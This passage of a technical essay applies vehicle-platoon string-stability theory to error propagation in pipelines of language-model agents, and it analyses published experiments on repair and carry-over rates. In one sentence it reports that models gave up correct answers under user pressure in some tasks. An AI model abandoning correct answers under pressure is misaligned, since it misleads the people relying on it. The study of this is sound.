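A vehicle can also use its own measured speed directly. Suppose it corrects gap errors with strength a and brakes in proportion to its own speed with strength c. Then T = a/(s² + cs + a), and the link damps every wave if c² ≥ 2a. Air drag has the same effect but increases fuel use. For this simple controller, a time headway is equivalent, because a target gap that grows with speed makes the vehicle react to its own speed with strength c = ah. The condition becomes h ≥ √(2/a).

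If all vehicles know the planned speed, they can react to deviations from it instead. They return to the fixed distance once the line travels at the planned speed. Riehl and colleagues' final controller uses this idea and combines string stability with accurate positions. With it, ten simulated aircraft in light turbulence used on average 13% less energy than in solo flight. This approach requires every vehicle to have a good measurement of its speed against a common standard.

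Messages from the vehicle ahead can't replace the absolute reference. *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller* (Farnam and Sarlette, 2018) shows that when vehicles aim to keep a fixed distance, errors still grow along the chain even if each vehicle also receives a version of its predecessor's command, as in cooperative cruise control. If messages were perfect, each vehicle could avoid this by adding its own gap to the running total it receives, which would give its distance from the leader. Farnam and Sarlette exclude this option because real channels introduce distortions.

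### Information from the leader or from several vehicles ahead

Suppose the leader does broadcast its position. Each vehicle can then correct its distance to the vehicle ahead with a rule Kₚ and its distance to the leader with a rule Kₗ. In the simple vehicle model, the link becomes

T = Kₚ / (s² + Kₚ + Kₗ)

For very slow waves, the gain no longer has to equal 1. Seiler and colleagues split their original controller equally between the two distances, which halved the gain at every frequency and lowered its peak from 1.21 to 0.605. The effect of all disturbances on all gaps then has a bound that doesn't depend on the length of the chain. With these numbers, the bound is about five times the peak effect of a disturbance on a vehicle's own gap.

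If each vehicle followed only the leader, disturbances wouldn't propagate, but a vehicle also wouldn't react when the one directly ahead braked unexpectedly. Using leader information is also difficult in practice because every vehicle needs an accurate, continuous measurement of its position relative to the leader, and broadcasts arrive with a delay, as *Optimal distributed control for platooning via sparse coprime factorizations* (2015) points out.

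Receiving data from several vehicles ahead partly remedies the problem. In *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges*, Wu, Zhang and Dimarogonas (2022) analyze a line of n followers that each receive data from r vehicles ahead. For a fixed n, their bound on the largest gap error contains the factor √(n/r), with n/r rounded up. For ten followers, this factor falls from 3.2 with a range of one vehicle to 2 with a range of three, and to 1 when each follower receives data from every vehicle ahead. The model ignores communication delays, which a longer range would worsen.

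According to Stüdli and colleagues, a limited communication range reduces the amplification but does not eliminate it, so the range may have to grow as the line of vehicles gets longer. A longer range also shortens the time headway that vehicles need. Middleton and Braslavsky describe a leader's broadcast as a communication range that increases without limit as the line gets longer.

### Why the choice of norm matters

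Whether time headway solves the problem depends on the definition of string stability. One definition allows a limited disturbance on a single vehicle and requires the energy of each gap error to stay within a bound. A stricter one allows disturbances on all vehicles and requires a bound on the total energy of all gap errors. *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (Farnam and Sarlette, 2018) proves that an ordinary controller with a long enough headway meets the first definition but fails the stricter one because of slow disturbances to the leader.

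In the simulation, each vehicle's controller commands an acceleration of a = 1/6 metres per second squared for each metre of error in its gap. If a long, slow push gives the leader an extra acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared, every follower must eventually match it, which requires a gap error of 0.1/a = 0.6 metres. No vehicle has a larger error than the one ahead, so the error is not amplified from one vehicle to the next. But it hardly shrinks either, so the combined error of n followers (the square root of their summed squared errors) grows as 0.6√n metres, reaching 6 metres for 100 followers.

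A disturbance to a follower does less harm than one to the leader, because the follower's own controller works against it. The leader has nobody to follow, so every vehicle behind it has to go along with its movement. Klinge and Middleton could prove a bound on the combined error because their disturbances enter only at vehicles that are following something.

With integral control, the vehicle builds up the required acceleration until the gap error is gone, which satisfies the stricter definition as well. The table gives Farnam and Sarlette's results for linear controllers, assuming a sufficient headway where there is one:

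| Target distance and information | Single disturbance, each gap | All disturbances, all gaps together |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance, measured to the vehicle ahead | fails | fails |
| The same, plus messages from the vehicle ahead | fails | fails |
| Time headway | passes | fails |
| Time headway plus messages | passes, possibly with a shorter headway | fails |
| Time headway plus integral control | passes | passes |

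The model leaves out sensor noise and engine limits, either of which may make integral control perform badly. Farnam and Sarlette therefore suggest a third definition, which allows a limited disturbance on every vehicle at once but measures the error in each gap separately. They consider it closer to practice, and time headway satisfies it without integral control. The combined error is still the better measure if every deviation does some harm, as when each agent in a chain places its own orders.

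### What carries over to AI agents

The theorem applies to vehicles with momentum that must return to an exact distance, not to agents that pass text. An agent that reads one message and writes another need not have anything like momentum, and a single pass along the chain has no slow or fast waves. A chain with different dynamics can damp errors even if each agent sees only its neighbour's output, as the forecasting chain in the previous section did once each agent relied less on its neighbour. Agents that manage stocks are more like the vehicles because orders add up to inventory over time, and Middleton and Braslavsky count supply chains among the systems with closely related dynamics.

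*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, is more optimistic and concludes that classical control tools "transfer directly" to systems that contain a language model. But the survey covers language models that supervise a conventional controller, which enforces stability. It also identifies bounding the language model's error as the central open problem. Without such a bound, nobody can guarantee that a link's gain stays below 1.

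The closest equivalent so far concerns the reasoning steps of a single model. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) bounds the final error by a product of sensitivities, one per step. A step's sensitivity is the largest factor by which it can amplify a small change in its input. The product can grow exponentially with the number of steps, much like gⁿ, but it is an upper bound, so a large product doesn't prove that errors grow.

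What vehicle theory offers is a set of predictions about which information agents should share, and experiments can test them.

For an agent, the counterpart of time headway is slack, meaning permission to be off target for a while. For example, an agent that manages a warehouse could close only part of the gap between actual and desired stock each week. Reading messages late doesn't have the same effect. A car with a delay reacts just as strongly, but to outdated information, so it needs a longer headway. If the analogy holds, errors should stop multiplying along the chain once slack passes some threshold. The chain would also respond more slowly to real changes.

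Giving every agent the original task and sources is the counterpart of giving every vehicle information about the leader. The reviewing agent in the Boeing example never saw the company's filings. Access to the filings should make the final error roughly independent of the chain's length, whereas access to the last few agents' outputs should only slow the error's growth. The perfect relay that Farnam and Sarlette rule out for vehicles is easy to build for agents because text, unlike a distance measurement, can be forwarded exactly, provided that software copies it and no agent paraphrases it.

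Agents that share a source also share its mistakes, just as everyone behind a leader has to follow its movement. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, an error in the shared input did far more damage than an error in one agent's input. An agent that relied only on the original task would also lose whatever the earlier agents had correctly worked out, so we would predict that using both works better, as in Seiler and colleagues' controller. A later section covers simulated supply chains run by language models, which allow a direct test of information sharing.

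**Comparison with an outside reference.** A vehicle's speedometer doesn't depend on what the vehicle ahead is doing. For agents, the equivalent is evidence that hasn't passed through the chain, such as a contract, a database record or the result of running a program. If each agent only compares its output with the message it received, every step can look acceptable while the result drifts far from the original. Checking outside evidence should limit the drift even if the messages stay the same. In the invoice example, checking the contract would have exposed the 40% discount. The check has to come in time, because in the model in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), late verification can itself make agents' beliefs unstable.

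Farnam and Sarlette's evenly increasing push suggests an experiment in which every agent in a chain has the same slight bias, such as a tendency to round up. Most tests instead insert one conspicuous error near the front. Agents built on the same model may all accept the small change in front of them and leave it uncorrected. The total error should then grow with the length of the chain until an agent consults the original source.

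## Random errors and lost messages at every link

The bound w/(1 − g) from the theory of vehicle lines assumes that every link adds the largest possible error in the same direction. Errors that vary at random partly cancel, so they build up more slowly. To see how much more slowly, let the new error w(k) in

e(k+1) = g · e(k) + w(k)

be random, with an average of b and a standard deviation of σ, and independent from link to link. The average b is the agents' bias. Variances of independent errors add, and multiplying an error by g multiplies its variance by g², so after n links

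variance = σ²(1 + g² + g⁴ + … + g^(2n−2)) = σ²(1 − g^(2n)) / (1 − g²)

The biases all point the same way and add directly:

average error = b(1 + g + g² + … + g^(n−1)) = b(1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

At g = 1 the sums are simply nσ² and nb. For twelve links this gives:

| Gain per link | Standard deviation after 12 links | Average error after 12 links | Limit for a very long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.66σ | 4.66b | 1.67σ and 5b |
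| 1 | 3.46σ | 12b | none |

With a gain of 0.8, the error is already close to its limit after 12 links. With a gain of 1, the random part of the error grows with the square root of the chain's length and the bias grows in proportion to the length, so going from 12 links to 48 doubles the random part and quadruples the bias.

Small biases are easy to underrate. Ten test runs of one agent would not reveal a bias of 0.3σ, because the average of ten runs is uncertain by about 0.32σ. Yet at a gain of 1, the accumulated bias exceeds the accumulated random error by the twelfth link. Random errors can also add up like a bias within a single run. If all n agents make the same random slip, the total error is n times the size of one slip, even though the slips average zero over many runs.

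### An experiment with twelve steps

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, update a record twelve times. The record contains a number called Value, a label that is A or B, and a level from 1 to 9. If the label is A, the agent multiplies Value by 1.25 and adds twice the level. If the label is B, it multiplies Value by 0.75 and subtracts twice the level. The agent then makes a small adjustment that depends on the decimals, sets the label to A if the new Value is below 70 and to B otherwise, and updates the level. Each agent sees only the rules and the current record.

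In the chain, a single agent carries out each step. In the star, four agents make separate proposals, and a judge reads them and decides. In the mesh, four agents make proposals, read each other's, revise their own and vote. All three arrangements pass one result to the next step, so the star and the mesh are also chains of twelve steps, with a group at each link. The cumulative error is the distance between the computed and the correct Value, summed over all steps. Each arrangement ran 100 times.

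| | Chain | Mesh | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls per step | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Spectral radius | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Cumulative error (mean) | 2,094 | 1,241 | 1,184 |
| Cumulative error (standard deviation) | 843 | 950 | 952 |
| Condition number | 9.95 | 13.00 | 28.61 |
| Difference in final Value after adding 15 to the input | 238 | 247 | 444 |

The chain has the lowest spectral radius but by far the largest cumulative error, which the spectral radius was supposed to predict. Parks and Alharthi start from a matrix P that shows which agent listens to which, and compute M = (I − 0.9P)⁻¹, which adds up direct and indirect influence. In a one-way chain, all eigenvalues of P are 0, so all eigenvalues of M are 1. In the star and the mesh, influence can circulate, which gives P an eigenvalue of 1 and M an eigenvalue of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. As in the forecasting chain, eigenvalues don't reflect growth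 along a one-way chain. They also don't account for the new errors that agents add at every step, which Parks and Alharthi give as the reason the prediction failed.

Their alternative is the noise calculation above with a gain of 1, which makes the typical error after t steps proportional to σ√t. If each step averages four independent answers, its noise falls from σ to σ/√4, so the cumulative error should be half as large. The chain's error was 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the mesh's. Given the spread between trials, a true ratio of 2 is plausible for the star and borderline for the mesh.

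Errors that the agents share would make averaging less effective. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, averaging k answers leaves a variance of

σ² · [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

A correlation of about 0.09 would explain the star's ratio, and 0.13 the mesh's. (The paper gives 0.06 for the star, which does not match its own formula.)

Averaging could account for most of the gap, but there are reasons to doubt that it did. No agent took an average. The judge could recalculate the answer, and the mesh decided by majority. Averaging should also have halved both the mean and the spread between trials, but the standard deviation was higher in both groups than in the chain. Perhaps the groups avoided a large mistake in many trials but still made it in others.

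The size of the errors also suggests that agents made gross mistakes. Unless a trial starts from an extreme number, the rules soon keep the correct Value between 34 and 116. The chain's average error per step is 175, more than twice the width of that range. An agent that wrongly left the label at A, for example, would make Value grow by a quarter at every step. The rules can also turn a tiny error into a large one. A Value of 69.99 gets a different label from a Value of 70, and one step later the two results are about 40 to 70 apart. The noise calculation assumes small errors and a gain near 1, and neither assumption fits this task well.

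The condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that M can stretch a vector, did better. It correctly ranked the three arrangements by sensitivity to a disturbance of 15 in Value, though a random guess would get the order right one time in six.

It is also unclear whether the last row of the table measures sensitivity. The agents ran at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the model choose its words partly at random, so two runs on identical inputs would differ even without a disturbance. The paper defines sensitivity as the difference between the final Values with and without the disturbance, and does not mention subtracting this random variation. Two faultless runs would both end between 34 and 116, at most 82 apart, but the measured differences are 238 to 444, so the agents' own mistakes must account for most of each difference. Comparing pairs of undisturbed runs would show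 how many of those mistakes the disturbance caused.

A third prediction, about how fast agents agree, was only partly right. The theory predicted that the mesh would agree fastest, but the star was faster. Parks and Alharthi call their work a case study. It used one model, one task and three arrangements, and the groups made five to eight times as many model calls as the chain. The study is good evidence that the spectral radius can mislead, but weaker evidence for the square-root rule.

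### Noisy and lost messages between vehicles

Noise accumulates in the same way when vehicles report their positions by radio. In *On stochastic string stability with applications to platooning over additive noise channels*, Vargas, Gordon and colleagues (2024) call a line of vehicles string stable if the average and variance of the gap errors both stay within bounds that don't depend on the number of vehicles. The average stays bounded if each vehicle is individually stable and has a peak gain of at most 1. For the variance, the gain must be strictly below 1 at every frequency above zero, as in disturbance string stability, because every link adds new noise.

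At zero frequency the gain has to be 1, but constant errors don't accumulate in the gaps. If every message places the car ahead 1 metre too far forward, each gap is only 1 metre too short. The twentieth follower, however, is 20 metres too far forward relative to the leader.

Vargas and colleagues simulated a line of 20 followers a million times. With a time headway of 3.2 time steps, the variance rose from vehicle to vehicle but levelled off. With a headway of 2.4, each vehicle settled down over time, but the variance kept growing along the line. Even with the longer headway, the long-run variance never fell from one vehicle to the next, so noise limits how accurate the last follower can be.

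If a message is lost, the follower has to act without it. It can reuse the last position it received, extrapolate from earlier positions, or act as if its gap were correct. *Mean square stability conditions for platoons with lossy inter-vehicle communication channels* (Gordon, Vargas and Peters, 2022) gives exact conditions under which the average and the variance of the errors settle over time. These conditions depend on the share of messages that arrive, the controller, and the rule for missing messages. That rule can also determine whether the error settles at zero or at a lasting offset.

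Random message losses can create a consistent offset. Suppose one message in five is lost and the follower reuses the last position it received. The position it uses is then a quarter of a time step old on average, and at a steady speed an old position always places the car ahead too far back. Extrapolating at the last known speed avoids this offset as long as the speed stays constant.

Some processes can tolerate only a limited rate of loss. *Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2004) shows that when an estimator tracks a process through an unreliable channel, there is a critical arrival rate below which the error variance grows without limit. In the simplest case, an error grows by a factor of a per step until a message arrives and resets it. If messages arrive with probability p, the average variance stays bounded only if

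a²(1 − p) < 1

For a = 1.2, at least 31% of the messages must arrive, and for a = 2 more than 75%.

Language-model agents lose messages too, mostly inside the software that connects them. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) identifies several places where this happens. The software may cut a tool's result to fit a budget or drop older parts of a conversation, and an agent may fail to pass on something it has worked out. The paper stresses that these losses are not random, because they depend on how the cutting rule applies to the structure of the data. A rule that always cuts the end of a table loses the same rows in every run, so repeating the run doesn't help. The vehicles in these models can detect a missing message, but an agent that receives a shortened text may have no sign that anything is gone, and then it can't compensate.

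### How much information a link must carry

The data-rate theorem gives the least information a controller needs to stabilise a process that would otherwise run away. In the version by Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, the process is

x(n+1) = a · x(n) + noise − correction

and at each step the controller learns about x only through one of M possible messages. The smallest number that works is the whole part of a, plus one. For any a from 1 to just below 2, two messages are enough, which is one bit per step.

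Suppose a = 1.5, the noise is between −1 and 1, x lies between −4 and 4, and the message gives only the sign of x. If x is positive, it lies between 0 and 4, so 1.5x lies between 0 and 6. Subtracting 3 shifts this range to between −3 and 3, and the noise widens it to between −4 and 4 again. The message halves the range of possible values, which more than offsets the 1.5-fold growth and leaves room for the noise. If the noise is sometimes very large, the controller also needs an occasional message reporting whether x is still within the expected range.

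If the number of possible messages can vary from step to step, an average of log₂ a bits per step is enough, which is 0.58 bits for a = 1.5. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that for a process with several growing patterns, the minimum is the sum of the logarithms of the unstable eigenvalues.

The theorem concerns a controller that acts repeatedly on the same process. A chain that passes a text along once has no such process to stabilise. The theorem fits better where an agent repeatedly adjusts something, such as a warehouse's stock. Even there, capacity is unlikely to be the bottleneck, since a note of 300 characters can carry hundreds of bits, though it may not contain the right information.

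### Summaries of summaries

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Suppose that information about a fact Z reaches each summary only through the one before. The data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, then says that no summary can contain more information about Z than its predecessor:

I(Sₙ; Z) ≤ … ≤ I(S₂; Z) ≤ I(S₁; Z)

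*ConCise* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to systems that rewrite a running summary after each round of research. For example, if each rewrite has a 5% chance of reversing a yes-or-no fact, the first summary contains 0.71 bits of information about that fact and the twelfth contains only 0.06.

The inequality limits information, not the size of errors. A link that multiplies every number by 1.2 loses no information, because dividing by 1.2 recovers the original, but it makes every error 20% larger.

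Text can lose information without looking damaged. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), small models rephrased sentences 50 times. When the models always chose the most likely next word, the text usually reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle within a few rounds. Llama-3.1-8B turned "We begin with a prologue" into sentences about "the story" and "the narrative", and the "we" did not return. The same inequality implies that rewriting can never make the outputs from two different starting texts easier to tell apart. If one starting text is right and the other wrong, rewriting can erase the error only by also erasing what distinguished the right text.

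To keep earlier conclusions from decaying, Yan and colleagues append a new conclusion in each round and leave the old ones unchanged. This also preserves any wrong conclusions.

Another remedy is to give later agents the original input, so they don't have to rely only on summaries. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, tested this with 21 open models solving mathematics problems in pipelines of three or four stages. In the most extreme case, Gemma-3-12B solved 15% of the problems when each stage saw only the previous stage's output, and 55.5% when every stage also saw the problem. A single call without a pipeline solved 79.5%. On a second set of problems, adding a placebo of similar length with nearly all the words blanked out recovered none of the lost accuracy, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the gain.

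Much of the damage came from one instruction. In a three-stage version, telling a stage to pass on a list of "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked" lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy by 36.5 percentage points. When the instruction also asked for the relationships between the quantities, the drop was only 7 points. In a pipeline that lost information between two stages, showing the original problem to the stage after the loss recovered 23.5 of 25 points, whereas showing it to the stage before the loss lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. These results support the prediction from vehicle theory that access to the original task limits errors, but the pipelines are too short to test whether it makes the final error independent of length.

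Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separates the effect of summarising once from that of summarising repeatedly. In a chain of eight agents, each plays one round of a game with hidden rules and leaves the next a note of at most 300 characters. The comparison is a single agent that plays all eight rounds and remembers everything. All six models learned less in the chain, and for most of them the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth round. The designers could state all the rules of each game in 300 characters, so the limit was not the obstacle.

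For GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where the chain lost most, the average scores in the last four rounds were:

| What the next player receives | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note based on the full record of all rounds | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Everything, because the player never changes | 4.24 |

Changing the agent caused no loss. Writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss, and 82% for GPT-6 Astra on its own ten worst games. These figures may be somewhat high because Liu picked those games for their large losses. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered about 61%. Asking for a better note, such as one listing what is confirmed and what is still open, hardly helped. A 1,500-character limit raised the chain's score from 1.65 to 3.83.

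Liu's explanation is that some rules become visible only over several rounds. An agent that has seen one round doesn't know which observations will matter later, so it leaves out ones that do, and later agents can't recover them from the notes. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time. Some of the apparent losses may be grading noise, since two models that graded the notes agreed only 91% of the time. A rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. When a note stated a rule wrongly, the next one corrected it 16% of the time and repeated the mistake 60% of the time.

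## How a language-model agent passes on, corrects or adds an error

The stability theorems for vehicles require each link to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than L times that amount, for some constant L. The peak gain of a linear cruise controller is such a constant, but nobody has a useful one for a language model. Inserting the word "not" into a 1,000-word contract changes the input by a tenth of a percent, but it can require an agent to reverse its answer about whether a discount is allowed. A good agent has to react strongly to a few small changes and ignore most others, so better models won't necessarily have a smaller L.

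*Large Language Models in the Loop* claims that control tools "transfer directly" because problems with a model correspond to familiar control problems. It treats a slow reply as a delay, a failed call as a lost message, the limited set of possible outputs as rounding, and a hallucination as a disturbance. If the disturbance has a known bound, and the conventional controller underneath can tolerate disturbances of that size, the whole system stays near its target. The survey calls this argument "a design template, not a theorem". The argument still lacks the bound, partly because a model can be just as confident when it is wrong, so its confidence doesn't reveal its error rate. The tools therefore transfer well for delays and lost messages, which engineers can measure, but not yet for wrong content.

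Other work has the same gap. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) derives stability conditions for AI agents that adjust or replace their own controllers during operation. Eslami and Yu include a term for the ambiguity of natural-language messages in their equations, but set it to zero and leave it for future studies.

### A model with two rates

Even without a way to measure the distance between texts, one can count how often an output is wrong. Let p(k) be the probability that agent k's output is wrong. The next agent's behaviour then depends on two numbers. The carry-over rate r is the probability that its output is wrong when its input is wrong, and the new-error rate i is the probability that its output is wrong when its input is right. Adding up the two cases gives

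p(k+1) = r · p(k) + i · (1 − p(k)) = i + (r − i) · p(k)

This has the same form as the recursion for errors with a size, with r − i in the place of the gain and i in the place of the new error. In a long chain, p(k) settles at the value p* that the equation leaves unchanged:

p* = i / (1 − r + i)

With a new-error rate of 2% and a correct input at the front, the probability of a wrong output is:

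| Carry-over rate | After 5 links | After 10 links | After 20 links | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The top row follows the product formula, in which no agent corrects an error. In the other rows, the chain reaches a balance where as many outputs turn from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The odds of a wrong output are then i to 1 − r. To keep the limit below 5% with a new-error rate of 2%, agents have to correct at least 38% of the wrong inputs they receive.

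If the carry-over rate is 0.9, the error probabilities of a chain with a wrong first input and one with a correct first input differ by 0.88ⁿ after n links. The difference is 28 percentage points after ten links and only 1 point after 36, so the early error hardly matters by then. The error rate has a bound that doesn't depend on the chain's length, much as string stability requires. But about one output in six is wrong, because the agents keep adding errors of their own.

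A test that plants an error at the start of a chain and tracks how fast it fades measures only r − i, where r is the chance that an agent passes on an error and i is the chance that it adds one to a correct input. Such a test can be very misleading about how often the chain's output is wrong. A planted error fades equally fast in a chain with r = 50% and i = 2% and in one with r = 68% and i = 20%, but the outputs end up wrong 4% of the time in the first chain and 38% in the second.

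In the model, both rates are the same at every link and depend only on whether the latest input is right or wrong. An output still counts as wrong if the agent has replaced one mistake with another. In some chains, it may matter whether an input is wrong or merely incomplete. It made little difference in Liu's chain of note-writing agents, because the next agent rarely repaired either kind of note.

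### Repairs and new errors in three-agent pipelines

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured both kinds of change on multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer. An executor sees the question and the planner's answer, then gives its own. A critic sees everything so far and gives the final answer. Barrak tested eight pipelines, assigning GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to these roles in different orders.

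The published repair and harm rates are shares of all questions, so they are not yet carry-over and new-error rates. They can be converted, because they correspond to whole numbers of questions from AGIEval, a set of 263 standardised-test questions. (The paper describes the rates as covering all three of its benchmarks, but they only fit the AGIEval counts, and there they fit exactly.) Over all eight pipelines, this gives:

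| | Planner | Executor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 2,104 | 377 (17.9%) | 287 (13.6%) | 228 (10.8%) |
| Wrong inputs repaired | – | 101 of 377 (27%) | 78 of 287 (27%) |
| Right inputs made wrong | – | 11 of 1,727 (0.6%) | 19 of 1,817 (1.0%) |

The carry-over rate is 73% at both links and the new-error rate is about 1%. Errors become rarer along this chain because the planner's error rate is well above the limit of about 3% that these rates imply. All three agents see the original question, so an executor can solve it again without having to find the flaw in the planner's answer.

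The constant rate is partly a result of averaging. As executor, Claude repaired 79 wrong answers and Gemini only 10. Barrak concludes that Gemini is a weak corrector, but Gemini never worked directly after GPT-4o, whose answers as planner were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 13% for Claude and 7% for Gemini. Claude followed GPT-4o in one pipeline. If GPT-4o made about as many errors there as in its other pipeline, at least 60 of Claude's 79 repairs were to GPT-4o's errors. That would mean Claude fixed more than half of the errors it received from GPT-4o, but at most about a third of those from Gemini or another copy of Claude. Ten more critics are unlikely to bring the error rate down to 3%, because the errors that survive are increasingly ones that these models can't fix.

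The reduction in errors also depends on the task. The executor and critic together reduced wrong answers by about 10% on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, and by 40% on AGIEval.

An agent's instructions also affect how many errors it makes. On programming questions, an all-Claude pipeline scored 61% when each agent simply passed on its answer and 98% with a structured handover, and Barrak credits the handover. However, Claude as planner in the structured pipelines was wrong only 4% of the time before anything had been handed over, compared with 46% for Claude working alone on the same questions. Most of the gain must therefore come from how the planner was prompted, which reduced the initial errors and left little for later agents to repair.

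An agent's carry-over rate can be far lower than 73% if it can easily redo the work. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) gave models 500 school-level maths problems, each with a confident but wrong hint. The hints lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 99.4% to 95.4%, so it still answered less than 5% of the problems wrongly. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 8.8 percentage points. A hint from a user isn't quite the same as a message from another agent, but in both cases the agent can either trust it or work out the answer itself.

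Chang and Geng also found that models gave up correct answers under pressure in 30.1% of cases on cause-and-effect questions, compared with 2.1% on maths questions, so a new-error rate measured on one task may be wrong by a factor of ten on another.

### Errors that change form

Singh and Pawar built a financial pipeline in which later agents never see the company filings. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output, shifting dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. The first two rows below come from a pipeline of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, and the last comes from a pipeline of GPT-4o-mini agents. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, a GPT-4o judge searched the agents' outputs for suspicious claims.

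| | Extraction | Calculation | Report | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted numbers still present | 96.8% | 92.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
| Share that survived the link | – | 95% | 71% | 92% |
| Planted errors that the judge flagged | 72.0% | 60.4% | 53.2% | 50.9% |

The second row, obtained by dividing neighbouring figures in the first, is this experiment's closest measure of a carry-over rate, and it clearly varies. The report-writing agent stands out, probably because it had to leave out some figures to keep the text short rather than because it recognised more mistakes. By the end, 39% of the planted numbers were gone, but the correction rate was only 26.6%, which suggests that some disappeared without the right number replacing them. Dropping a number also doesn't remove the conclusions drawn from it, so a report that omits the planted $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3% rise is still wrong.

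Singh and Pawar's main claim is that errors become harder to detect as facts turn into calculations and then into prose. The judge's falling success rate may not support this, because it is calculated from all 346 errors at every stage, including any that have dropped out of the text and that the judge therefore can't flag. If the GPT-4o-mini agents lost errors at the same rate as the Gemini agents, the share of remaining errors that the judge flagged rose from about 74% after the first stage to 84% after the last.

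A software check that compared numbers with the correct values gives better evidence. It flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors at the first, second and third handovers. Singh and Pawar subtract these figures from 100%, call the results "escape probabilities" (24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%), and conclude that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery by the third handover. But these percentages measure how often the check missed an error, not how often an agent passed one on. They also appear to be shares of all 346 errors, although earlier corrections had left only 70.2% of the planted numbers in the text at the second check and 24.6% at the third. As shares of the errors still present, the misses are roughly 22%, 26% and 57%. The check did miss more errors once they were embedded in prose, but the increase is much smaller than in the published figures.

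Errors also got past all three checks more often than Singh and Pawar's formula predicts. Multiplying the probabilities of escaping each check, as the formula does, gives 10.6%, but 23.1% of the errors escaped all three because the later checks mostly flagged errors that the first had already flagged. Even so, 16.2% of the planted numbers remained in the final text when every handover was checked, compared with 58.4% when the same check was run only at the end.

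### Predicting an error from the exchange between two agents

Averages over many handovers don't show what happened in any particular one. If an agent writes "the figure above doesn't match the table, so I recalculated it", it is presumably less likely than usual to have carried over an error. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) describes IE-Prop, a method that uses such information from a finished exchange to estimate the probability that the receiving agent's output is wrong.

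The method works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an output is wrong. Its formula for an agent with one sender is

log-odds of error = b + (1 − p) · δ₀ + p · δ₁

Here b is a score based on the receiver's own uncertainty, and p is the estimated probability that the sender was wrong. A small neural network takes the exchange as input and outputs δ₀, the adjustment if the sender was right, and δ₁, the adjustment if it was wrong. In effect, each exchange gets its own new-error and carry-over rates. A positive δ₁ is consistent with a receiver adopting a wrong message, and a negative δ₁ with a receiver correcting it. In an earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, a riskier sender could only raise the receiver's risk. For longer chains, IE-Prop uses its estimate for each agent as p for the next agent.

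Suppose b = −2, δ₀ = −1 and δ₁ = 3. The receiver then has a 5% chance of being wrong if the sender was right, and a 73% chance if the sender was wrong. If the sender has a 20% chance of being wrong, the receiver's true risk is 0.8 · 5% + 0.2 · 73%, or about 18%. IE-Prop averages the log-odds instead of the probabilities, which gives only 10%. Ganguly and colleagues prove a bound on this discrepancy. It matters less if the goal is only to rank outputs by risk.

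The experiments tested IE-Prop in four-agent systems built on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On maths and medical questions, IE-Prop beat a version that saw only the receiver's text in 46 of 54 comparisons. In sequential systems, passing risk estimates down the chain raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655. The score improved in all nine combinations of dataset and model size, but 0.655 is still far from reliable.

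On medical questions that the sender answered correctly, IE-Prop still predicted which receivers would answer wrongly, with an AUROC of 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.88 for the largest. The probability of a new error, i, therefore varies widely between exchanges instead of being fixed, and the text of an exchange helps predict how risky it is.

A test by Ganguly and colleagues argues against reading the fitted δ₀ and δ₁ as measurements of the two rates. They gave the method correct information about whether each sender had been right, and then the opposite. The correct information gave better predictions in the sequential systems, by 0.27 on average, but the false information gave better predictions, by 0.28, in a hierarchy, where a final agent summarises the answers of independent specialists. Extra training on the true states fixed the problem but hardly changed the accuracy of the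 predictions, so accurate predictions do not prove that the method has separated carried-over errors from new ones.

### From single agents to whole systems

Yu and colleagues designed a matrix method, REPA, to calculate how a whole system responds to errors based on how each agent responds, without testing every combination. Where an error can reach the final answer by several routes, REPA adds up the predictions for each route.

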